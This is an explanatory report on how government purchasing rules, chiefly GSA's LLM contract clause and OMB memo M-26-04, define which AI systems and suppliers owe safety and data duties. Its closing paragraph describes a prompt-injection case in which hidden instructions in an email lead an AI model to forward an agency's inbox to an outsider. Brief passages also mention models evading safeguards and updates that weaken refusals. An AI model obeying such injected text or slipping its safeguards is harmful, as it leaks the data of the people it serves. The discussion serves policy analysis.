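# Using government purchasing to define which AI systems a safety standard covers

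## What does it mean to define covered AI systems by government purchases?

Governments buy AI systems from private companies and can write safety requirements into the contracts. Those requirements apply only to the system the government bought or to the company that sold it. Such a rule uses a purchasing test, meaning that it covers a system or its seller because a government buys the system or is about to buy it.

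Suppose a United States agency buys a chatbot through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's primary civilian purchasing agency, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. A GSA contract clause on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind most chatbots, took effect on October 19, 2026. Under the clause, the seller has 72 hours from discovery to report a security incident in the chatbot that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, and must then send daily updates until the problem is resolved, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause doesn't apply when the same company sells the same chatbot to a bank, and a rival that sells only to banks has no duties under it.

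A rule's scope determines which products and sellers owe its duties, such as the 72-hour reporting deadline. Drafters can therefore change what a rule does by rewriting only its scope. GSA's June 2026 draft applied whenever an LLM would process government data. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), that wording might have covered a contractor whose own office software happened to run government data through an LLM. The final version applies only where the government is buying a product in which the LLM is a "material feature". For example, the June wording could well have covered a consulting firm that sells an agency a written study and uses a chatbot in-house to summarize the agency's files. The final wording excludes that firm, so the reporting deadline doesn't apply to it.

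### Three designs

The narrowest design, a system-level duty, covers only the system sold. Under GSA's clause, the seller of the chatbot must report on that chatbot and the government data it handles.

A wider design uses the purchase to reach the whole company. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would treat any company that provides a frontier model to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) as a covered contractor, and its list of covered incidents includes the theft of a model's weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though this bill would leave it to the Secretary of Defense to designate which models count. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without its developer. The bill's wording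 on theft is not limited to the model that the Pentagon bought. Read literally, it would include the theft of a model that the company had never offered to any government. A duty that reaches this far into a seller's business is a company-wide duty. (The same list does narrow elsewhere: a compromise of the supply chain counts only if it could reasonably affect the model or system that the Pentagon received.)

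The remaining design counts only purchases above a set value. S. 5601, a Senate bill from September 2026, would cover companies that have Pentagon AI contracts totaling at least $100 million and also meet a test based on research spending, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

A value threshold determines only which sellers are covered, so it can be paired with either a system-level or a company-wide duty. S. 5601 is closer to a company-wide duty. Covered companies would have to report on how they vet staff, control access and prevent model theft, and those practices are hard to confine to one product.

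### How a federal purchase works

An agency that wants a chatbot usually begins with a solicitation, a document that describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The solicitation also sets out the contract clauses, the individual terms the winner must accept. The first draft of the LLM clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), directed contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, to insert it in both solicitations and contracts. A company therefore sees what the clause requires before it bids and can raise its price to cover the cost or decline to bid.

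The company that signs the contract with the government is the prime contractor, and firms that do part of the work under it are subcontractors. The prime contractor may not have built the chatbot. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one firm develops the model, another hosts it and a third integrates it into the application that the agency receives. The prime contractor can also be a reseller, which sells another company's AI product to the government and may know very little about how the model works.

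The prime contractor owes the incident report, but the model's developer may be the only firm that knows about the incident. Contracts address this gap with flow-down clauses, which the prime contractor must also impose on its suppliers. For example, a 2026 Department of Energy clause on "unbiased AI" flows down to subcontractors at every tier (Tillipman 2026, *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

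The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, governs individual contracts. Agencies add their own supplements, and GSA's LLM clause is part of GSA's supplement. Most federal AI purchases go through Part 12 of the FAR, which treats the product as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Part 12 steers agencies toward the terms a seller already offers its commercial customers and limits what agencies can add. This makes it somewhat harder to attach special safety duties to AI bought as an off-the-shelf product.

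The FAR does not cover some government deals. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a two-year prototype deal under an Other Transaction agreement. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the parties to such an agreement negotiate its protections and dispute procedure themselves, within the limits of federal law. A clause that the FAR requires agencies to insert in other contracts is included only if someone negotiates for it.

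Changing the FAR or a supplement normally requires formal rulemaking, with a published proposal and a period for public comment. A class deviation, which is an agency's approved departure from the standard regulations for a whole group of purchases, is quicker because contracting staff can use it before any formal rulemaking. For example, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires contracting officers to use a revised text on information security instead of the text in the official code. GSA issued its LLM clause by the same route, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause was available for immediate use. The drawback is that an agency can also quickly replace scope wording adopted this way.

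A rule with a value threshold can count either a contract's ceiling value, which is the most the government may spend under it, or its obligated amount, which is what the government has legally committed so far. When the Pentagon announced contracts with four AI developers in July 2025, each had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), but the Pentagon may end up paying much less. Suppose an agency signs a contract with a $200 million ceiling and has committed $5 million after a year. If a $100 million threshold counts ceilings, the seller is covered from the day it signs. If the threshold counts obligations, the seller is still not covered after that year and may never be.

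### Why lawmakers turn to purchasing

The most obvious advantage of a purchasing rule is that it needs no general licensing law. Licensing would require a company to get permission before releasing a model to anyone, and that idea has met stiff resistance in the United States. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order on government evaluation of frontier models before their wider release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. According to Tillipman's article, the White House had canceled an earlier signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, and the signed version cut the government's early-access period from 90 days to 30.

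Tillipman argues that the government can use purchasing to compel companies to take part in the evaluations, even though the order says it does not require them to. Congress can pass a law that sets a condition on what agencies buy. The president can issue an order that budget officials and agencies then translate into contract terms. A single agency can also act alone by writing participation into a solicitation, either as a pass/fail condition or as a way to earn a better score. Tillipman thinks the better score is often more powerful at first, though it looks milder, because companies that want the contract change what they do before anyone has announced a mandate. The scoring advantage can later become a requirement. Her precedent is FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies, became a practical necessity for companies that wanted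 to sell them cloud services, and only later got a statute.

I find this persuasive as an account of how pressure builds, but less persuasive as a forecast for frontier models. Cloud authorization had years to become established, while the order's evaluation process was new when she wrote.

Rules about what the Pentagon buys also fit naturally into the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year. The Institute for Law & AI counts that act among Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. Vincent (2026) writes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that S. 5601 would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to help enforce safety and transparency standards before Congress passes any broader AI law.

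A government can also use its position as a buyer to demand information. It might want to know who has access to an AI company's model weights, whether a model has evaded its safeguards, or whether anyone has tried to steal it. Much of this information is private, and a company with no legal duty to disclose it can decline, but refusing is harder if the company wants a contract. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) points to cybersecurity as an example. Laws required incident reports from industries such as finance and health, but reporting was voluntary for much of the private sector. The Pentagon made reporting a condition of its contracts, so any company that wanted to bid had to set up a way to report incidents.

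Government purchasing also comes with remedies that contracting officers already know how to use, whereas a new regulator would have to build its own. The government can terminate a contract or make compliance a condition of payment, as the Department of Energy does with its AI clause. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance may also face a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment.

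The government can use remedies only if it catches violations, however, and its record of catching them in cybersecurity is poor. The Pentagon had let many suppliers assess their own compliance. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers in which 70 percent claimed compliance based on self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. An AI clause that relies on sellers to report their own incidents risks the same problem, perhaps a worse one, since few agencies have staff who could check the reports.

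The government's bargaining power is also less certain than its size suggests. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the Pentagon the federal government's biggest technology buyer and notes that its contract requirements can become de facto rules. But Sanchez-Graells, in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, writing about the United Kingdom, challenges the presumption that the public buyer has more bargaining power than sellers of digital technology. Schoemaker's figures give that challenge some support. Of more than $760 billion in annual federal contracts, AI accounted for $3.3 billion in 2022, less than half of one percent. That figure predates the large chatbot deals, and a company such as Microsoft or Google has plenty of other federal business to protect, but a developer that sells mostly to private customers has less federal business to lose.

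### The buyer's needs and the public's risks

Even if every contractor complied, a purchasing test might cover the wrong systems. An agency picks a product because it does a job at an acceptable price and on acceptable terms. Nothing in the buying process ensures that the systems agencies pick are the ones that could do the most harm to people outside the agency.

The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic show how far apart they can drift. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. In early 2026 it refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a step that a court later temporarily blocked. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Oracle. A rule that covered only the parties to those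 agreements would have included Oracle and missed Anthropic, because of a quarrel over contract terms. Claude was no less capable after the quarrel than before it. (S. 5601 might avoid this particular result, since it reaches companies that have entered Pentagon contracts or seek to, and Anthropic's 2025 agreement had a $200 million ceiling. Much would depend on how the Pentagon counted the money.)

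The seriousness of the mismatch depends on what the standard is meant to protect. A purchasing test covers roughly the right systems if the goal is to protect government data, because agency staff will put that data into the systems their agency buys. The test works less well for preventing the theft of model weights, because a powerful model is just as useful to a thief whether or not an agency has bought it.

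## How do federal contract rules say which AI systems are covered?

Two federal texts from 2025 and 2026 show how drafters word a purchasing test. One is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, and the other is GSA's clause on LLMs. The memo sets out what agencies' contracts must achieve, while the clause is contract language that binds a seller directly. The two texts cover noticeably different purchases, even though GSA's first draft borrowed its definition of an LLM from the same executive order as the memo.

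### The OMB memo

In July 2025 the president signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set two principles for the LLMs that agencies buy. An LLM should be truthful when a user asks for facts, and should acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. It should also be politically neutral, so developers should not build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

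In December, OMB issued its instructions as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). OMB told agencies to include terms on these principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend one.

The requirements apply to "any LLM procured by an agency", however the agency deploys, modifies or uses it. They set no minimum price, are not limited to a list of risky uses, and apply whether or not government data goes into the model. They cover a ten-person trial of a chatbot that drafts press releases in the same way as a system that a whole department relies on.

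Coverage therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as an LLM and what counts as procuring one. The memo uses the executive order's definition of an LLM, which is a generative AI model that is trained on "vast, diverse datasets" and can answer prompts in natural language. The definition gives no figure for how much data is vast and no measure of what the model can do. Vought mentions "small language models" only when discussing models that agencies build for themselves, which leaves some doubt about whether the memo covers small models bought from vendors.

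The term "procured" excludes some LLMs that agencies and contractors use. A footnote exempts LLMs that an agency acquires under a free, open-source license from the requirements, although the agency should still check them against the principles before using them. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative purposes, for example when the contractor chose the tool and the contract neither called for it nor needed it. A firm's use of a chatbot to tidy up its invoices is therefore excluded, unless the contract requires the firm to use an LLM.

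The memo also excludes some cases in which an agency encounters AI without buying it for its own work, such as when a regulator writes rules for private AI or an agency examines an AI product because a criminal suspect used it.

The memo has no exemption for ordinary office software. When an LLM is built into another product, the agency must still ask how the model was developed and how it operates, but the level of scrutiny can vary. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, where truthfulness is likely to matter more than political neutrality. For every LLM, the agency must request a basic set of documents, such as the acceptable use policy and the model card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model. The agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, as Vought suggests a public-facing chatbot might. This is a reasonable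 way to write a broad scope, because covering a trivial product adds little work.

For AI models other than LLMs, the agency must consider whether to apply the requirements. If it decides that they should apply, the contract terms become mandatory. The memo's guidance for that decision discusses only generative tools, such as those that produce images or voices, and doesn't specifically address models that sort or score things.

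The memo does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Federal law defines them broadly as systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and excludes routine business systems such as payroll. The memo therefore covers a Department of Defense chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay, but not a model inside a targeting system. For national security systems, Vought refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

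OMB left the contract wording to the agencies. It asked them to mark the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate a contract when a vendor refuses to fix a problem. The Department of Energy's "unbiased AI" clause takes the same approach by including a condition on payment.

M-26-04 complements an earlier OMB memo, M-25-22 of April 2025, which deals with buying AI in general. The older memo is not confined to LLMs, but it excludes widely available commercial products, as BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) points out. BSA, a trade association for business software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted GSA to copy and extend that exclusion. A purchase can therefore fall under only one of the memos. For example, M-25-22 is meant to cover an image-sorting system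 built for an agency, but M-26-04 covers it only if the agency so decides. M-26-04 may also cover a popular office suite with an LLM inside that M-25-22 excludes.

### March: "Artificial Intelligence capabilities"

GSA's clause went through three versions in about seven months, each with a different test for which AI systems it covered. GSA released the first in March 2026 for its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies use to order commercial products on terms already agreed.

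Under the March draft, contracting officers were to insert the clause in solicitations and contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase GSA did not define. GSA defined "AI System" by reference to the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law. The law's definition covers software that works even partly by machine learning, so it includes fraud detectors and image classifiers as well as chatbots. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation systems. But an officer deciding whether to insert the clause had to interpret "capabilities", and the draft did not say that the statutory definition determined when the clause applied.

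The draft also imposed duties that went beyond its own trigger. A contractor would have had to disclose every AI system it used in performing the contract, and it would have been responsible for another company's AI that it was "using as part of performance". Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* therefore read the clause as required both when the government receives AI and when the contractor merely uses AI to do the work. On that reading, an engineering firm hired by an agency to inspect a bridge would be covered if it used an AI tool to check its drawings.

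The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products to the government, objected strongly in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. It warned that GSA appeared set to put the clause in every Schedule contract, whether or not it served any purpose there. The Coalition drew a comparison with California, where critics of an early privacy proposal had complained that its definition would cover spreadsheets and calculators. The state ended up limiting the definition to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

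The Coalition suggested sorting AI use into three tiers. Incidental use meant AI embedded in ordinary commercial tools, supporting use meant custom workflows that help with the work, and core use meant AI that makes decisions or directly produces what the government receives. The clause would cover only core use. A simpler alternative was to apply the clause only where the AI system was a priced product on the Schedule.

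### June: government data processed by an LLM

GSA published its second version on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The March title referred to safeguarding AI systems in general, while the new title referred to safeguarding data within LLM systems. The trigger changed to match, so an officer would insert the clause "when Government data will be processed by a LLM".

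This excluded a lot of older technology. For example, an image classifier that runs on government photographs handles government data, but it isn't an LLM. In another respect the draft may have become wider, because the trigger no longer mentioned what the government was buying. It might therefore have covered the consulting firm that uses a chatbot in-house. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) also pointed out this risk in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

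GSA added two exceptions. The first exempted LLMs embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor or map navigation system, and came from the 2022 law. The second exempted LLM functionality that was incidental to the main purpose of what the agency was buying.

More than 75 comments followed over the summer, according to Will, and many of the useful ones were about single words. The same association of sellers wrote again under a longer name, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) first addressed the phrase "processed by". A document often passes through several programs before it reaches a model. For example, one might strip out the formatting and another might cut the text into short passages. The draft did not settle whether those steps counted as processing by an LLM, and the Coalition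 asked GSA to count only data submitted directly to the model.

The Coalition also expected contracting officers to insert the clause as a precaution. This was most likely in umbrella contracts, where an agency agrees general terms first and places individual orders later. When an officer signs such a contract, nobody may know whether any order will involve an LLM, so leaving the clause out looks riskier than including it. The Coalition wanted officers to use the clause only after documenting a finding that an LLM would process government data.

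The word-processor exception referred to "common" products, a term nobody had defined. It also used the phrase "embedded in," which poorly described how much of this software works, since many products send text over the internet to a model that another company hosts. Such a product might not qualify for the exception, although its risks were the same as those of a product with the model inside it.

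The other exception depends on whether an LLM is incidental to the purpose of a purchase. BSA objected to this test because an agency may have several purposes, and they may change. It preferred a test based on the nature of the product. It gave the example of a work management platform with AI features for ranking tasks. The platform still works if the agency turns those features off, so BSA thought it should be exempt whatever the agency's purpose was.

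BSA also objected to the draft's definition of an LLM system, which included the hosting infrastructure, knowledge bases and search tools around the model. Under that definition, an ordinary search engine for an agency's files could become part of a covered system if a chatbot used its results. BSA went much further than asking for a narrower definition. It wanted the clause to apply only to companies that develop LLMs, which would have excluded many of the firms that sign government contracts.

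### September: a material feature and direct contact with data

GSA published the final version on September 28 as a class deviation. The test that Mondaq (2026) sets out requires both that the LLM be a "material feature" of what the government buys and that government data be "submitted directly to or produced by the LLM".

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA also listed the kinds of product it had in mind, including chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems (which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) and LLM-enabled document or productivity tools.

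The clause has two exclusions. One covers LLMs in a contractor's internal or back-office systems that the government neither buys nor uses, even if some government data passes through them. The other covers products in which the LLM is "incidental or ancillary". The Wiley alert describes a stricter version of this second exclusion, which applies where the LLM functionality isn't required, the government doesn't access it, and it isn't used on government data. When an exclusion applies, the clause is "self-deleting", meaning it has no effect even if it is printed in the contract.

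Some of the changes closely match the comments, though it is hard to prove which comment caused which change. The Coalition had asked for a reference to data submitted directly to the model, and GSA adopted the phrase "submitted directly to". The exclusion for internal tools addresses the complaint about consultants. For precautionary insertion, GSA chose self-deletion instead of the Coalition's proposal. In theory, self-deletion makes an unnecessary clause harmless, but the seller has to work out whether the clause applies.

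The final version is narrower in most respects, as most descriptions say, but it is probably wider for office software. The June text used the word processor as an example of an exempt product, while the September text expressly includes document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature.

The second condition, on government data, seems unlikely to exclude many products that agencies buy and use. "Government data" consists of what the government puts into the LLM and what the LLM produces for it, so the text a chatbot writes for agency staff will ordinarily count. Most exclusions would therefore have to come from the "material feature" requirement.

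GSA also narrowed the data definitions. Inputs now cover data submitted "by or on behalf of" the government, while the June draft also included data created for it, and outputs no longer include metadata and logs. GSA also defined "government usage context", which the earlier drafts had used without explanation. It means records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or support a significant inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, a record of hundreds of questions about one foreign port might reveal a great deal, while a count of the words an agency processed in a month would reveal very little.

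Whether the clause applies also depends on which agency is buying. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) applies GSA's deviations to all of GSA's own contracting activities and procurements. If another department buys the same chatbot through its own contracting office, GSA's clause isn't automatically included, although M-26-04 still applies. The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on October 19. Contracting officers can add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor must get something of value in return.

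Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some of the earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### Five purchases under four rules

The differences are easier to see with particular purchases. Suppose a civilian agency makes each of these through GSA, and the information involved is not public:

- The agency subscribes to a chatbot for its staff.
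- It buys licenses for a word processor that includes an AI assistant.
- It hires a consultant to write a study, and the consultant chooses to summarize the agency's files with an LLM.
- It buys specialized software that sorts photographs of storm damage by severity and generates no text.
- Its own staff download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and use it on the agency's computers at no charge.

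| Purchase | GSA clause, March draft | GSA clause, June draft | GSA clause, final version | OMB memo M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Word processor with AI assistant | Unclear; exempt if the statutory definition governs | Exempt if the LLM counts as embedded | Covered if the assistant is a material feature | Covered |
| Consultant using an LLM internally | Unclear; covered on Jenner & Block's reading | Possibly covered | Excluded, unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise | Not covered |
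| Image classifier | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the agency decides so |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Not covered, because there is no contract | Not covered, for the same reason | Not covered, for the same reason | Exempt if the license is free and open-source |

Only the chatbot is classified the same way everywhere, and the word processor's classification is the least stable. If an agency that already had a word processor pays extra for a new edition because of its assistant, the assistant is very likely a material feature. If the assistant came free with a routine renewal and the agency has switched it off, the product appears to be excluded. Many purchases will fall between these two cases, such as a word processor with an assistant that nobody asked for but half the staff use every day.

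Whether the final clause applies to the consultant depends on the agency's choices as well as the consultant's, because the contracting officer can specify that it applies even when it otherwise wouldn't. Legal 500 notes that other contract terms on handling government information remain in force even without the clause, so the consultant still can't paste the agency's files into any chatbot it likes.

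GSA's clause does not cover the open-weight model because there is no contract to put the clause in. If the agency pays a company to host the same model, there is a contract and the clause applies. The OMB exemption is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on the license. GSA's final clause defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not, and distinguishes it from a fully open model. Some companies publish their models' parameters under licenses that restrict their use. It is debatable whether such a license is a "free, open-source license," and unclear whether an agency that pays nothing has "procured" the model.

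### The choices behind the wording

The hardest choice was probably what to call the technology. "AI" is so broad that sellers could plausibly object that it covers calculators. "LLM" is easier to apply, but it separates products by the form of their output, which may have little to do with the job they do. In the storm-damage example, one company might sell a conventional classifier, while another sells a general-purpose model that can analyze photographs and also answer questions in English. The agency wants the same severity score from both. Under M-26-04, only the second product is an LLM, and the memo applies to it regardless of how the agency uses it.

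A materiality test reduces the number of trivial products in scope, but whether a product is covered can change during the contract. Software companies routinely add AI features through updates, so a product with no LLM when the agency bought it may depend on one a year later. Under M-26-04, agencies should consider asking vendors for new disclosures when the vendors integrate new AI features, which partly addresses this problem. GSA's test is based on what the government "is procuring", so it is harder to apply to a product that changes after the purchase.

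Agency officials, not an independent body, decide borderline cases under both texts. The agency decides whether to extend the memo's requirements beyond LLMs, and the contracting officer decides whether to insert GSA's clause and can override its exclusions. "Material feature" is not among the new definitions that the Wiley alert lists, and under GSA's regulation an undefined word keeps its common dictionary meaning, so two officers could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same office suite. A seller that relies on self-deletion also takes a risk, because a disagreement over whether the clause applied might emerge only after a security incident that the seller didn't report.

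These rules are mostly about protecting government data and getting accurate answers. M-26-04 covers truthfulness and political neutrality. The final GSA clause governs who may see, keep and train on the government's information, and requires reasonable efforts toward accuracy. The government may also test a covered LLM for "safety," among other things, and a seller has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. The March draft worked partly against safety, since it would have barred a system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own discretionary policies.

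The scope wording suits those aims fairly well. If the worry is that a vendor will train its next model on tax records, it makes sense for coverage to depend on whether an LLM receives those records. The model's capability hardly matters, because a weak chatbot can leak a file as easily as a strong one. That is why neither the memo nor any version of the clause has a capability threshold.

A safety standard that borrowed GSA's wording could cover weak models and miss more capable ones. If the standard required sellers to test whether their models could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a company selling a small model that summarizes meeting notes would have to run the test, because the model is a material feature and the notes are government data. The clause would not cover a much more capable model that agency staff downloaded for free. The drafters could keep the purchase as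 the trigger and add a condition about the model itself, as Senator Gillibrand's bill does by having the Secretary of Defense designate frontier models. Neither the OMB memo nor GSA's clause would help them write that condition.

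## How far do the duties reach behind the company that signs the contract?

OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that agencies often buy LLMs through resellers and integrators. The company bound by the contract may then depend on a developer that has no contract with the government.

A reseller can usually download some of the information agencies want, such as the model card and acceptable use policy, because developers tend to publish it. But it can't download unpublished information, such as a test result showing that last week's update made the model easier to misuse.

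Most federal contractors integrate or use models they can't control, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026). Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* adds that prime contractors typically can't see a developer's training data, model architecture or development process, so asking them to verify these independently would be impractical. The Coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but this complaint is hard to dispute.

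### Following one notice up the chain

Suppose an agency buys an assistant from a reseller. The assistant runs on a cloud host's servers and uses a model from a separate developer. The developer then updates the model, and the new version refuses fewer dangerous requests.

GSA's final clause sets a seven-day deadline for reporting weaker safety guardrails and requires 30 calendar days' written notice before a planned material change, such as replacing the LLM. If the developer is retiring a model on its own schedule, the reseller has five business days after the developer's notice to give its own, according to Legal 500. The reseller therefore needs to know what the developer did to tell which deadline applies.

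The developer has to give the first notice, but it may not do so for two reasons. It may not have tested for the change in behavior, and so have nothing to report. Or it may know about the change but have no duty to tell anyone, because its standard terms require it to warn customers before it retires a model but not when there is a change in how often the model refuses requests.

If the developer does send a notice, it goes to the cloud host. The host may serve thousands of customers and not know which of them sell to federal agencies. The host may also switch customers to the newest version automatically, so the agency could be using the new model before the reseller has read about it.

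The reseller might then receive a release note describing the new version as more helpful, and would have to work out that this partly means "less likely to refuse". GSA's March and June drafts counted the seven days from when someone identified the change, and a reseller with no testing staff may never identify it. The agency could use the weaker version for months without anyone in the chain clearly missing a deadline.

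The agency's one way around the chain is to test the model itself, which the clause gives it the right to do. GSA's March draft would also have required the contractor to provide the tools for this. Testing could catch an unreported change if the agency has people who can design the tests and rerun them after each update.

Contractors can also try to bind developers through their own contracts. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) advises them to obtain contractual rights to advance notice of model changes. A large integrator may be able to get such a right from a developer, but a small reseller that accepted the developer's terms by ticking a box on a website probably can't.

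The deadline for retired models avoids much of this trouble because it starts when the provider gives notice, so the reseller only has to forward a notice it has already received. The June draft was stricter. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a requirement that contractors give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing any LLM, and provide access to the old and new models side by side for an evaluation period. A reseller whose developer gave two weeks' warning could not have complied. The final clause requires such a reseller to make best efforts to give the agency access to the successor model.

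### Three ways to reach a supplier

GSA changed how the clause reached suppliers in each version. The March draft used one broad category, the "Service Provider", defined as any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. A Service Provider did not have to be a subcontractor. In the example, both the cloud host and the developer would have qualified.

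A company that hasn't signed a contract isn't ordinarily bound by it, so the March draft made the prime contractor responsible for the provider's adherence to the clause. Under the draft, the clause would also prevail over the provider's own commercial terms. That could work between the agency and the reseller, but it would not obviously give either of them any right to make the developer do something it had never agreed to do.

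Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would certify that its AI provider complies with the whole clause, but its only agreement with that provider is a click-through contract it can't negotiate. A false certification can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act. A company in that position might reasonably raise its prices or stop selling to the government, and neither would make the model safer.

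In June GSA replaced the single category with four roles: LLM Developer, LLM System Operator, LLM System Integrator and LLM Service Provider. Judging by their names, the developer makes the model, the operator runs it, the integrator builds it into a larger product and the service provider supplies the service. Each role had its own companion clause, and a company that filled two roles would have received both clauses.

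This matched each company's duties more closely to what it could do. The developer could receive terms about how it trained the model, while the host received terms about how it stored the data. The prime contractor could either pass the applicable terms down in its contracts or collect attestations, which are signed statements from suppliers that they have met the requirements.

Attestations are cheaper than renegotiating contracts, but their reliability depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. In the Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity, far more suppliers claimed compliance than achieved it.

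The June draft still depended on suppliers' willingness to sign. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that some AI providers have no contractual link to the government and may not even know that they are supporting a federal contract. A developer that offers a general-purpose model to millions of customers could have hundreds of resellers asking it to accept federal terms, each for the sake of a few sales.

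GSA's September version requires the prime contractor to pass terms on to any subcontractor that both performs AI work and handles government data. The AI work can be design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring, which are categories from a risk management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Handling includes storing, processing and training on the data. The duties apply only to the extent that the subcontractor handles government data.

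For the reseller in the example, this shortens the list of suppliers. The cloud host runs the model and receives the agency's prompts, so it is covered if it is a subcontractor. The developer is covered if the prompts also go to its servers. But if the host runs its own copy of the model and the developer never sees the prompts, the prime contractor doesn't have to pass the clause to the developer.

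The word "subcontractor" may shorten the list further. GSA's March definition expressly included companies that weren't subcontractors, but the September flow-down applies only to subcontractors. A developer that sells access through a standard online agreement could argue that it is an ordinary commercial supplier, not a subcontractor, even when it receives government data.

The final clause still mentions the four roles from June, but GSA removed the definitions and the companion clauses. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether GSA will issue new ones. If it does, developers could again receive their own set of terms.

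The prime contractor has less responsibility than it did in March. It must still use "best efforts" to carry out due diligence on the relevant subcontractors, according to MeriTalk, and it can rely on attestations and existing audits as proof. It must report a material violation within 72 hours of "actual knowledge". This knowledge standard protects an honest reseller from liability for violations a developer hides from it, but it also gives a less scrupulous reseller a reason not to ask many questions. A lot therefore depends on how seriously contracting officers take the due diligence requirement.

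### Should duties follow the data?

The September rule is close to what Nvidia had requested. Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI and also publishes open-weight models. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote to GSA over the summer, as Will reported. Companies that publish models for others to run have an interest in this principle because they would have no obligations for models running on someone else's computers.

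BSA wanted a developers-only clause that would place the duties mostly on whoever made the model, whereas Nvidia's proposal would place them on whoever holds the data. BSA would have included other service providers only when they design, build, deploy and operate custom LLM systems for the government, because it thought ordinary service providers would probably be unable to comply.

If the aim is confidentiality, Nvidia has the better argument. Suppose an agency's tax records pass through the host's servers and never reach the developer. Only the host could leak the records, keep them too long or let an employee read them. Making the developer sign terms on data storage would add paperwork without protecting the records.

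The argument is weaker for safeguards. The developer chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse and tests whether those refusals hold up. A host can add filters and restrict access, but it usually can't retrain the model. If an update makes the model more willing to help write malicious code, the developer is most likely to know and best placed to fix it. Under a data-based rule, the developer may have no duties because it never received any government documents.

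Even confidentiality depends partly on training. LLMs are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them. An AI assistant that reads an agency's email might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the inbox to an outside address. How well the model resists depends substantially on how the developer trained it, so the government's data could leak through a weakness in the model even if the developer never handled that data.

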